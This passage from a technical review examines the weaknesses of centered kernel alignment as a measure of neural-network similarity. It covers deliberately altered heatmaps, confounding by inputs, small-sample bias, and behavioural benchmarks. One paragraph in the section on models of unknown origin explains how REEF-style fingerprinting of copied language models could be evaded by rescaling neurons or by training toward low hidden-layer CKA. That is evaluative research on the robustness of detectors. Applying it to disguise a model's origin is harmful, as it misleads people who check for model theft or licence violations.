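The number λ sets how much the heatmap counts, and the procedure adjusts it during training. It starts at 500. If validation accuracy has dropped more than a chosen threshold below the original, the procedure multiplies λ by 0.8. Otherwise, it divides λ by 0.8. Training therefore pushes the heatmap towards the target about as hard as the accuracy threshold allows.

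Davari and colleagues tried three targets: high CKA between the first and last layers, high CKA between all layers, and low CKA between all layers. They repeated this with RBF kernels of different bandwidths and with a small eight-block vision transformer. The heatmaps and accuracies below are for test images the procedure hadn't used.

| Network and kernel | Accuracy before (%) | First and last layers made similar (%) | All layers made similar (%) | All layers made dissimilar (%) |
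|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, RBF, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Raising CKA never reduced accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points. Lowering linear CKA in the convolutional network had a similarly small effect. However, the vision transformer made about 30% more errors after its layers had become dissimilar, and so did the convolutional network when CKA was lowered with the middle bandwidth. Davari and colleagues describe the vision transformer's loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for the two targets with high CKA but not for the third.

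The difference between raising and lowering the CKA score is plausible given how CKA works. To make all layers look alike, the network only has to carry one strong feature through every layer. Making them all look different requires a new arrangement of the inputs at each layer, while still passing on the information needed for the output.

The procedure can also produce heatmaps that no one would expect from training. Davari and colleagues drew a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword on an eight-by-eight grid and used these drawings as targets. The resulting heatmaps closely resemble the drawings, and the networks are between 85.3% and 85.7% accurate. The heatmaps are not perfect copies because Davari and colleagues prioritized accuracy. When they permitted a larger drop in accuracy, the match improved and the networks became less accurate.

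Davari and colleagues ran a more practical test on wide networks, whose heatmaps often contain the block structure. They took versions of ResNet-34, a standard residual network, with two to five times the usual number of channels, and trained them for 15 epochs to produce the heatmap of the ordinary-width version. They did the same with networks in the style of VGG, an older convolutional design without skip connections.

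| Network | Width | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with the narrow network's heatmap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ×2 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-34 | ×4 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-34 | ×5 | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| VGG style | ×2 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| VGG style | ×4 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| VGG style | ×8 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| VGG style | ×10 | 92.3 | 92.0 |

The structures typical of wide networks disappeared, and the heatmaps became nearly identical to the narrow network's. Among the VGG-style networks, the narrow one is only 85.9% accurate. The widest has much the same heatmap after training but is still six points more accurate. Networks with similar heatmaps can therefore differ in accuracy, even within one family and on one data set.

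The new heatmaps were not specific to CIFAR-10. When Davari and colleagues ran the altered ResNets on Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue images the networks had never seen, the heatmaps still resembled the narrow network's heatmap on the same images. This suggests that the procedure changed how the layers respond to inputs in general, though two data sets, even very different ones, are limited evidence.

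Davari and colleagues also plotted the top two principal components of the last hidden layer in the network whose layers had all become similar, to see how it had reached its target. The classes spread out around a common centre in the original network, but part of a single class had moved far from all the other images in the altered one. The training objective did not specify moving points, so this solution arose from the procedure itself.

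They regard this as support for their theorem about subset translations, but the theorem explains why a score falls, and here the scores rose. The effect of extreme points shared by several layers fits better, especially since a whole group of images moved. Moving a single image would have had little effect on the HSIC estimator they used. This explanation is an inference, because the plot covers only the last hidden layer.

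### What counts as the same function

Davari and colleagues conclude that CKA can be made arbitrarily high or low without changing a network's functional behaviour. For the trained heatmaps, their evidence that behaviour stays the same is mostly accuracy, but networks with equal accuracy can still differ on many images. The original network gets 14.1% of the test images wrong, and the one trained to have dissimilar layers under linear CKA gets 14.6% wrong. If their errors never coincided, the two networks would disagree on 28.7% of the images. The actual disagreement is probably much lower because the distillation loss pushes the outputs together, but Davari and colleagues do not report how often the predictions agree.

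They also ran a version in which the network learned from the correct labels instead of the original's outputs. The accuracies were almost the same, at 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.4% for the three targets. In this version, the two networks start from the same point, but the objective doesn't train them to agree on individual images.

Accuracy on corrupted images gives some further evidence that altering the heatmaps did not make the networks less robust. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The original network averages 66.0% on it. The networks with altered heatmaps, which had trained only on clean images, average 65.7% (first and last layers similar), 66.0% (all similar) and 65.5% (all dissimilar). However, the test compares only averages, and it covers only the linear CKA runs, which had already lost the least accuracy.

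The rescaled ReLU network avoids this problem, since it gives the same output as the original for every input. But the two networks would change differently if we fine-tuned them. Amplifying a neuron by 10 makes the gradient for its outgoing weights ten times as large and the weights themselves a tenth of their former size, so ordinary gradient descent changes them 100 times as fast relative to their size. The incoming weights change 100 times more slowly, because they are ten times as large and their gradient is a tenth of what it was.

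A defender of CKA can also reply that the score should have changed, because CKA measures how inputs are arranged inside a layer and the altered networks arrange them differently. The researchers retrained these networks for many epochs, and one network moved part of a class far from everything else. A good measure of geometry should detect that change.

I think this reply defends the score well, but not how people use it. Researchers have taken heatmaps as evidence about what wide networks learn, which layers are redundant and where forgetting happens. These are claims about function, and the altered heatmaps show that a heatmap can look quite different while accuracy stays nearly the same. The reply is also weaker for rescaled neurons, because each neuron still responds to the same inputs in the same proportions, and only the scale of its response has changed.

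A stronger defence of CKA is that ordinary training does not push a network towards a chosen heatmap, such as one that looks like a goblin. The experiments show which combinations of heatmap and accuracy are possible, but give little evidence about how often two normally trained networks with the same behaviour have very different scores. There is reason to think that extreme rescaling is rare. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start with equal sums of squares, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 raises the total by a factor of about 50, so continued training with weight decay would tend to reverse the change.

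Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue more generally that networks can solve hard tasks in only a few ways. They prove that if two networks' adjacent layers match up to linear maps, and every neuron contributes to the task, then individual neurons must correspond one to one. But for ReLU networks, the theorem matches neurons only up to rescaling, which can lower CKA to 0.20, as in the example above. Smooth activation functions such as softplus don't allow this rescaling, so for them the theorem also fixes each neuron's scale.

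However, ordinary training does sometimes produce very uneven representations. The altered network's solution resembles the dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found in networks that were not trained to match a target heatmap. The precise control over which scores go up and which go down is still unusual.

Small changes are much less of a concern. In the earlier table, a factor of 1.1 leaves CKA at 0.98 or more. Because CKA is a cosine between centered Gram matrices, we can bound such effects. If a change to the network alters the centered Gram matrix by a fraction ε of its size, measured with the Frobenius norm, CKA with the original is at least √(1 − ε²), so a 10% change in the matrix can't lower the score below about 0.995.

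Two recent papers rely on results of this kind. Le and colleagues prove that if one representation converges to another entry by entry, their CKA converges to 1. *AttnDiff* (2026), a method for recognizing copied language models, includes a bound showing that CKA stays near 1 when the Gram matrices are close. A low score between a network and a modified copy therefore means that the geometry has changed substantially, though the change may involve only a few neurons or inputs. These results help little with separately trained networks, because their Gram matrices may not be close.

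### Models of unknown origin

Davari and colleagues advise being most careful with models of unknown origin, and this advice applies to altered weights too. If one laboratory trains two networks with the same recipe and different seeds, a tenfold difference in the scale of one neuron would be surprising. We don't know how networks from strangers were trained or modified, and someone may have had a motive to change their scores.

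Tests of whether one language model derives from another face this problem. In *REEF* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues run both models on 200 questions, take the activations of the last token at layer 18, and treat a high linear CKA as evidence of a common origin. Models derived from Llama-2-7B scored about 0.997 against it, and unrelated models about 0.22. Zhang and colleagues claim in a theorem that "column-wise" scaling doesn't change the score, but their proof multiplies the whole matrix by one number, and their experiment used a single factor of 0.8. They did not test uneven rescaling of neurons, which can change CKA. They did try to evade their own test by fine-tuning a model, but they penalized the CKA of its output scores, not of its hidden layers. This either failed to lower the similarity or left the model repeating "and and and". Tang and colleagues found a different weakness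 when they tested REEF on newer models, where all 672 unrelated pairs scored above the threshold of 0.5, with an average of 0.728. *FNF* (2026) likewise reports a CKA of 0.91 between two unrelated models, ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B. Tang and colleagues also tested reordering neurons, which left REEF's score at 0.9998 or higher, but they did not test rescaling them. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduces REEF but also divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, which would cancel any rescaling of single neurons. In that version, the correct source model came first in 15 of 22 cases. Because normalization generally rules out exact rescaling of the hidden state, a developer who wanted to disguise a model would more likely have to train it towards low CKA in the hidden layers while preserving its outputs, as Davari and colleagues did with image classifiers. Neither Zhang and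 colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tried that attack on REEF.

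## High scores produced by shared inputs and small samples

Two untrained networks can have a CKA near 1, even without outliers or altered weights. CKA compares how two layers arrange the same inputs, and those inputs already have an arrangement before any network processes them. Ordinary CKA is also above 0 by chance, and the chance level can be close to 1 when there are few inputs and many neurons.

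### Trained, random-label and untrained networks

Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer convolutional network. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, trained another on the same images with random labels, which a network can only memorize, and left the third untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the first network and each of the other two was high whether or not they started from the same random weights. A common starting point therefore doesn't explain the result.

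The three networks nevertheless had very different-looking filters in their first two layers. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. Linear probes trained on these layers also differed in accuracy on test images. Davari and colleagues conclude that a high CKA score doesn't mean two layers have learned similar or equally useful features, though researchers often interpret it that way.

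The probes are better evidence for this than the filters. CKA ignores rotations, so two layers can have different filters but the same Gram matrix. A difference in probe accuracy shows that the layers differ in something a linear classifier can use, though that difference may lie in low-variance directions that barely affect CKA.

A short calculation shows why even random filters give high scores. Let X be the centered inputs themselves, for example the pixel values of the images, and let a linear layer multiply them by a matrix W of independent random weights. The layer's Gram matrix is XWWᵀXᵀ. On average WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the layer's Gram matrix is on average a multiple of XXᵀ, the Gram matrix of the inputs. For Gaussian weights, a layer of m neurons and inputs with a participation ratio of r, the scores are approximately

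CKA(input, random layer) = √( m / (m + r + 1) )

CKA(random layer 1, random layer 2) = m / (m + r + 1)

If r is 10, two random layers of 64 neurons have a CKA of about 0.85, and two of 512 neurons have a CKA of 0.98. Convolutions and ReLUs change the exact values, but any two wide layers that roughly preserve the distances between images will have a high CKA.

### Regressing out the similarity of the inputs

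*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the similarity between inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related. Its example uses the first layer of ResNet-18. Two copies with large random noise added to every weight had a CKA of 0.99. A network pretrained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although one would expect the second pair to be more similar.

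Their remedy works on the Gram matrices:

1. Compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs.
2. Find the multiple of K₀ that best fits the layer's Gram matrix K, which is α = tr(K₀K) / tr(K₀²), and subtract it to get the residual K − αK₀.
3. Drop the residual's negative eigenvalues, because HSIC requires a matrix without any.
4. Do the same for the other layer and compute CKA between the two results.

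The deconfounded score (dCKA) still does not change under rotation or overall scaling. In the ResNet example, it was 0.43 for the two random networks and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair, so the pretrained and fine-tuned pair now scores higher, as expected.

Without the third step, dCKA would be a partial correlation. If c₁₂ is the CKA between the two layers, and c₁₀ and c₂₀ are their CKA values with the inputs, the cosine between the residuals is

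(c₁₂ − c₁₀c₂₀) / √( (1 − c₁₀²)(1 − c₂₀²) )

The formulas above give c₁₂ = c₁₀c₂₀ for the two random linear layers, so the result is 0. Dropping the negative eigenvalues raises it again. For two large, independent random symmetric matrices, that step alone produces a cosine of 32/(9π²), or about 0.36. Real residuals have more structure than random matrices, but 0.43 may not be far above what unrelated residuals would give.

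Cui and colleagues ran four tests, with these results:

| Test | CKA | dCKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs that score above random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of noise levels separated in the right order across 19 kinds of corrupted images | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation with domain similarity, images | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation with domain similarity, text | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

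The first test compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each pair scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks did. In the third and fourth of the network's eight blocks, dCKA identified every trained pair and CKA identified none. Neither identified any in the last four blocks. CKA's average identification rate of 0.24 across the eight blocks therefore comes from the first two, where it must have identified nearly all the pairs. These blocks are closest to the input, where confounding should be worst, though the gap between trained and random pairs in the first block was wider with dCKA.

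The second test added increasing amounts of noise to a pretrained network's weights. A good measure should rate the less noisy version as closer to the original, whatever images the networks process. Cui and colleagues used 19 kinds of corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C and counted how often the scores for neighbouring noise levels were clearly separated. dCKA did better than CKA but still succeeded in only 29% of cases. When all the inputs came from one domain, the success rates rose to 65% for CKA and 80% for dCKA.

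dCKA improved on CKA most in transfer learning. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on a sentence-similarity task in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and measured how far each version had moved from the pretrained model. They expected larger changes for languages less similar to English, which had the most pretraining data. But under CKA, the Russian version was surprisingly close to the pretrained model. They computed each language's score on sentences in that language, so differences between the data sets affected the comparison. dCKA put the languages in nearly the expected order, but there were only four. The image version of the test also had only four domains (photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings), and CKA already did fairly well there.

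The last test measured whether networks with similar representations, as judged by CKA, also have similar accuracy on corrupted images. Removing the input similarity barely changed the correlation, which rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

### Whether the shared geometry is real

A defender of CKA can reply that the early layers of a trained and an untrained network score high because they are similar. Both remain close to the input, so they arrange the images in much the same way. If CKA is supposed to measure geometry, then the score of 0.99 is correct.

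Deconfounding fails when two layers pass their input on unchanged. The layers are identical, but subtracting K₀ leaves nothing of either Gram matrix, so dCKA becomes 0/0. If the layers change the input only slightly, dCKA depends entirely on the small part of their geometry that differs from the input's. A network may also have learned to preserve the arrangement of its inputs, and the regression removes that structure too.

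CKA therefore measures how similar two arrangements are, while dCKA measures how similarly two networks have changed the arrangement they received. The latter is closer to what researchers mean when they ask whether networks have learned the same thing. Cui and colleagues accept that ordinary CKA is meaningful within a single domain, for example when comparing seeds or architectures on one data set, and expect dCKA to lead to similar conclusions there. They add that neuroscientists may sometimes want to keep the structure of the inputs.

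Davari and colleagues' three networks all processed images from one domain, and high CKA between their early layers could be mistaken for a sign of shared learning. A simple safeguard is to compute CKA between each layer and the raw inputs, and between each layer and an untrained network. If a trained layer is as similar to an untrained layer as to another trained layer, the score between the two trained layers is not evidence of shared learning.

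Deconfounding helps less in deeper layers, possibly because the influence of the inputs is no longer simply additive there. Cui and colleagues also tried regressing out the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the input's. This improved detection of trained pairs in deep blocks, but it discards whatever the earlier layers contributed.

### The score of pure noise

Early layers at least share their inputs' structure. With too few inputs, ordinary CKA is high even for two tables of unrelated random numbers.

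If two such tables each have n rows and p columns of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, an input's dot product with itself is a sum of p squares and is about p. The dot product of two different inputs is a sum of p independent products, with mean 0 and variance p. Each Gram matrix therefore has n diagonal entries near p and about n² other entries whose squares average p.

When we multiply the two Gram matrices cell by cell, the diagonal contributes n × p², and the other products cancel on average. The squared entries of either matrix add up to about np² + n²p. Dividing gives

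CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p)

With 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs this is 0.80. If the two tables have different widths, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes √( p₁/(n + p₁) · p₂/(n + p₂) ). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the same formula with an extra 1 in each denominator, a version statisticians had already derived for the RV coefficient.

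| Neurons in each layer | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The neurons of a real layer are correlated, which lowers the chance level. We can calculate it exactly for any pair of layers by asking what CKA would be if we shuffled the rows of one table, so that row 1 no longer belonged to the same input in both. Averaged over all possible orders, the shuffled Gram matrix L becomes a multiple of the centering matrix, tr(L)/(n − 1) · H. The average of tr(KL) is then tr(K)·tr(L)/(n − 1), while the denominator of CKA stays the same. This gives

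average CKA after shuffling = √( r_X · r_Y ) / (n − 1)

where r_X and r_Y are the participation ratios of the two representations, computed on these n inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25 in both layers, the chance level is only 0.025, however many neurons there are. For 4,000 independent Gaussian neurons, the participation ratio on 1,000 inputs is about 800, which gives 0.80 again.

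The worked example in the first section had a CKA of 0.70 for four inputs. In Y, all four inputs are equally far apart, so reordering them does not change its Gram matrix, and every pairing of rows gives 0.70. The score therefore does not indicate whether the two layers agree on which inputs are similar.

Small samples may also have contributed to the ResNet scores of 0.99 and 0.95. Cui and colleagues computed them from 20 images with the ordinary HSIC formula. With that few images, the formula gives a chance level of 0.53 even when the participation ratio is 10. Davari and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of early layers by using the debiased estimator, which leaves out the diagonal.

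### Brain recordings

Neuroscientists often have more measured features than inputs, because each person or animal can view only a limited number of images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* examines how this affects comparisons between brains and neural networks.

A preliminary test compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. The formula for unequal widths predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. The predicted score can't go higher because the first table's width is fixed, and CKA approaches 1 only if both tables have many more columns than rows.

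The main experiment used brain recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. The functional MRI (fMRI) data covered three people and 720 images. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, covered three people and 1,854 images. The study compared these recordings with layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, which is designed to imitate the brain's visual system. It repeated each comparison with the images in shuffled order and with random numbers in place of the brain data.

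Under ordinary CKA, the random numbers had high similarity to both networks. The real and shuffled recordings showed the same rise in similarity to the networks in later layers, so that rise alone is not evidence about vision. For fMRI, the correct order scored slightly higher than the shuffled one, and for MEG there was no difference. Debiased CKA was 0 for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for fMRI in the correct order, and showed no such alignment for MEG.

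The shuffled control is more informative than the random one. Neighbouring points in the brain respond alike, but columns of random numbers are uncorrelated, so random data of the same size can have a much higher participation ratio and a higher chance level. Shuffling keeps the correlations in the brain data and removes only the match between images. The shuffled control also shows how ordinary CKA can change from layer to layer without any real alignment, since the chance level changes with each layer's participation ratio.

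### Recording only some of the neurons

Debiased CKA corrects for having too few inputs, but an experiment may also record too few neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that having too few neurons lowers the score. CKA's denominator compares each representation with itself, so each neuron is also compared with itself, which makes the denominator too large. The numerator compares neurons from two different populations, so it doesn't have this problem.

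Their approximation for the expected debiased score is

true CKA / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) · (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) )

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations, each measured with unlimited inputs. If both populations have a participation ratio of 300 and we record 200 neurons from each, two perfectly aligned populations score about 0.40. With a participation ratio of 25 they score 0.89. Apart from a small constant, this is the formula for two random layers of limited width, which makes sense because such layers are like two samples of neurons from one infinitely wide layer.

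Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that also leaves out the products of a neuron with itself. On synthetic data whose true CKA was 1, it recovered that value even from small samples of neurons, while the usual debiased score was well below 1. They also applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes in each animal.

Some bias remains because CKA is a ratio, and dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the ratio. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, which is one reason they study its unnormalized relative, centered kernel distance.

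The correction for missing neurons matters less for artificial networks, where we can usually record every neuron in a layer. It becomes relevant if we keep only a random subset of a large layer's neurons to save memory, or treat a network as a sample from a much wider one.

### Noise that raises the score

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that adding noise to a representation can raise its ordinary CKA with another representation, even though noise should make the two less similar. In their main setup, the language model Qwen3-14B read 1,024 image captions and wrote 128 tokens about each imagined scene. They averaged the model's final-layer activations over those tokens and compared the averages with a vision model's representations of the actual images.

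To check that averaging didn't raise the scores for some trivial reason, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averages 100 times, and ordinary CKA went up. They report that ordinary CKA also rose when they shuffled the captions so that images and captions no longer matched. Debiased CKA did not show this inflation, and they used it for their main results.

The increase from noise follows from the Gram matrix. In a very wide layer, independent noise adds about the same amount, s, to every input's dot product with itself and almost nothing to the other entries. After centering, K becomes K + sH. This extra diagonal matches the diagonal of the other layer's Gram matrix, so the numerator of CKA grows. The denominator grows too, but a small amount of noise still raises the score as long as

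CKA(X, Y) < √( r_Y / r_X )

where X is the layer that receives the noise. If both participation ratios are equal, any score below 1 will rise at first.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs, both layers have a participation ratio of 100, and their CKA is 0.30. Adding noise with four times the variance of the original activations raises the score to 0.38. But the noise also spreads the variance over many more directions, so the chance level rises from 0.10 to 0.27. The margin above chance shrinks from 0.20 to 0.11, even though a reader of the raw score would think the layers had become more alike.

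### Claims that models converge

The chance level matters especially for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Larger models are often wider, so if their participation ratios also grow, CKA on a fixed set of inputs can rise even if the models are not converging. In the extreme case of independent neurons, going from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons on 1,024 inputs raises the chance level from 0.50 to 0.89.

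*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both width and depth can inflate similarity scores. Depth can inflate them when researchers report the highest score among all pairs of layers, because a deeper network has more pairs and so more chances of a high score. The study calibrates each score against a null distribution obtained by permutation. This method shuffles which inputs belong together, recomputes the score many times, and measures how far the real score lies above the shuffled ones.

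After calibration, the apparent convergence in measures of global structure largely disappeared. Models trained on different kinds of data still showed significant agreement on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower convergence than the raw scores suggested.

The chance level also matters for REEF, the model-fingerprinting method from the previous section. REEF uses 200 questions and 4,096 neurons, and at that size ordinary CKA between two tables of independent noise would be 0.95. Real activations are far more correlated than noise, but shuffling the questions would show how much of the high scores between unrelated models is due to chance.

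Shuffling provides an empirical zero point, but Xiong and colleagues point out that this doesn't fix the bias from sampling only some inputs or neurons. In the earlier example of two perfectly aligned populations, the debiased score would be near 0 after shuffling, but the score without shuffling would still be 0.40 instead of 1.

A shuffled baseline doesn't account for the effect of shared inputs. Two untrained networks that process the same images would easily beat it, because both preserve some of the original similarities between the images. A claim that two networks have *learned* something in common therefore needs two baselines, both computed with the same number of inputs and the same layer widths as the trained networks. Shuffling the rows of one network's activation matrix gives the score expected by chance, and running untrained networks of the same architecture on the same inputs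 gives the score expected without learning.

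## Ding, Denain and Steinhardt's tests against functional behaviour

For any similarity measure, we can construct a case where it fails, so CKA's failures on such cases don't show that another measure would do better. Ding and colleagues compared linear CKA with PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance on the same collections of trained networks, and judged each measure by how well its scores tracked what the networks could do.

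Ding, Denain and Steinhardt were responding to earlier papers that had defended CCA for its invariance to invertible linear maps and CKA for its results on the layer-matching test. In *Neural Network Representations*, a blog post about the work, Ding and Steinhardt (2021) object that any measure can look good if its supporters choose the test.

Their own standard has two parts, with names borrowed from statistical testing. A measure has sensitivity if it responds to changes that alter behaviour, and specificity if it doesn't respond to changes that leave behaviour the same. It needs both, since a measure that always returned 0 would have perfect specificity but no sensitivity.

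Ding and colleagues work with distances, so a larger number means that two representations are less similar. For CKA, the distance is 1 minus the score. They also scale every representation to the same overall size, so the Procrustes distance doesn't depend on units.

### Two simple tests on BERT

The specificity test used five pairs of BERT base models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The models in a pair differed only in pretraining seed. Ding and colleagues ran both models on sentences from MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, and computed the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both. Because the two models learned the same task from the same data, their corresponding layers should be close.

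Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model is further from layer 7 of a model trained with a different seed than from any layer of its own model, so changing the seed produces a larger distance than moving from the middle of the network to either end. CKA does better, placing the other model's layer 7 nearer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes falls in between. Its distance between two layers of the same model exceeds its distance between seeds once the layers are four or five apart.

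Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization mostly adds noise to a layer's small principal components. A network's layers can pass these components on, so the components stay similar across the layers of one network but differ between networks. CCA may give them too much weight.

For the sensitivity test, they deleted principal components from a layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes on what was left. The probes had to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, a task known as SST-2. A distance of, say, 0.1 means something different under each measure, so Ding and colleagues used the average distance between models with different seeds as a baseline. They counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance than a change of seed does. In the last layer, where the probe starts at 80% accuracy and chance is 50%, the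 results were:

| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Under CKA, a layer that has lost more than half of its advantage over chance still looks closer to the original than another seed's intact layer does. About 23 of the 768 components remain at that point. (The paper's introduction speaks of the top 10 components, which doesn't match the 97%.)

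The order of the three measures fits how they weight components. Deleting components lowers CKA according to their squared variances and Procrustes according to their variances (see the section on high-variance directions). With PWCCA, the surviving directions still correlate perfectly with the original and the deleted ones contribute nothing, so the score is roughly the surviving directions' share of the total weight. PWCCA's weights grow approximately with the square root of the variance, so low-variance components have a much larger share than in CKA or Procrustes.

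PWCCA fails one test and CKA fails the other, so someone who ran only one test would have concluded that the measure that passed it was clearly better.

### Scoring a measure against behaviour

Both tests also rest on assumptions: that networks from different seeds are essentially the same, and that deleting components does important damage. Ding and colleagues replaced these with a measured quantity. Given a distance and a behaviour that can be expressed as a number, such as accuracy, their procedure is:

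1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some respect, for example in seed and layer.
2. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For every representation in the set, compute its distance from the reference and the difference between the two accuracies.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. Suppose the reference layer has an accuracy of 80% and three other layers have 78%, 70% and 60%, so they differ from it by 2, 10 and 20 points. Distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 put the layers in the same order and give a Spearman correlation of 1. Distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 swap two layers, and the correlation drops to 0.5. Using ranks allows comparison between measures with different scales.

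The reference is the most accurate model because two poor models can go wrong in different ways, so they may have very different representations despite equal accuracies. Good models have fewer ways to differ, and a model that is less accurate than the reference is more likely to be far from it.

Ding and colleagues don't expect correlations near 1 on any single behaviour, because a distance measure should also respond to differences that that behaviour doesn't reveal. They look for a measure that does fairly well on many behaviours.

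### The four benchmarks

In the layer-depth test, the language set contains all 12 layers of 10 BERT base models pretrained with different seeds, or 120 representations. The behaviour is the accuracy of a linear probe on either SST-2 or QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The image set contains 14 layers from each of five small residual networks (ResNet-14) trained on CIFAR-10, with probes on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

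For each of the 10 BERT models, Ding and colleagues made 14 versions of each of layers 8 to 12 by deleting between 0 and 767 of the layer's components. They again used SST-2 probes.

The fine-tuning seed benchmark uses 100 models from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models reached about 84% accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracies ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on one part of HANS, a test set of misleading sentence pairs. In that part, the two sentences share their words but one doesn't follow from the other, as with "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor".

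The last benchmark varies everything that depends on the seed and measures behaviour as accuracy on challenge sets. For language, it uses 100 BERT medium models (8 layers of 512 neurons), one for each combination of 10 pretraining seeds and 10 fine-tuning seeds, and tests them on two "stress tests", one about antonyms and one about numbers. For images, it tests 100 ResNet-14 networks on each of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

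The table shows the Spearman correlations, averaged over layers where a benchmark covers several separately. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the image networks, whose layers have more neurons than there were inputs.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Size of set | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth, language | QNLI probe | 120 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Layer depth, language | SST-2 probe | 120 | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
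| Component deletion | SST-2 probe | 140 × 5 layers | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS accuracy | 100 × 12 layers | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Challenge, language | Antonym test | 100 × 8 layers | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Challenge, language | Number test | 100 × 8 layers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| **Language average** | | | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.544 |
| Layer depth, images | CIFAR-100 probe | 70 | 0.507 | 0.485 | – |
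| Layer depth, images | SVHN probe | 70 | 0.372 | 0.363 | – |
| Challenge, images | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | 100 × 14 layers × 19 corruptions | 0.057 | 0.060 | – |
| **Image average** | | | 0.307 | 0.303 | – |

The published image results contain a small error. The paper's summary lists 0.041 for CKA on CIFAR-10-C, but the 19 individual values in the appendix average 0.057. Using 0.057 would raise CKA's image average from 0.307 to 0.312, which doesn't materially change the comparison because CKA and Procrustes are practically tied on images. Under Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that Ding and colleagues report, Procrustes is slightly ahead of CKA on both image probes.

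### Where CKA falls behind

CKA has the highest Spearman correlation in five of the nine rows, though only by about 0.01 to 0.05. Its average is above PWCCA's on language and level with Procrustes's on images. Klabunde and colleagues summarize the study as showing that Procrustes generally tracks behaviour better than CKA and PWCCA. That is fair for the language average, but Procrustes leads there more because it is consistent than because it often ranks first. It never has the lowest correlation of the three on a language task, while CKA has the lowest on component deletion and HANS.

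The deletion benchmark strongly affects the language averages. Without it, they are 0.518 for CKA, 0.523 for Procrustes and 0.479 for PWCCA. The deletion benchmark is also the most artificial of the four, because training doesn't normally remove the smallest 600 components of a layer and leave the rest untouched.

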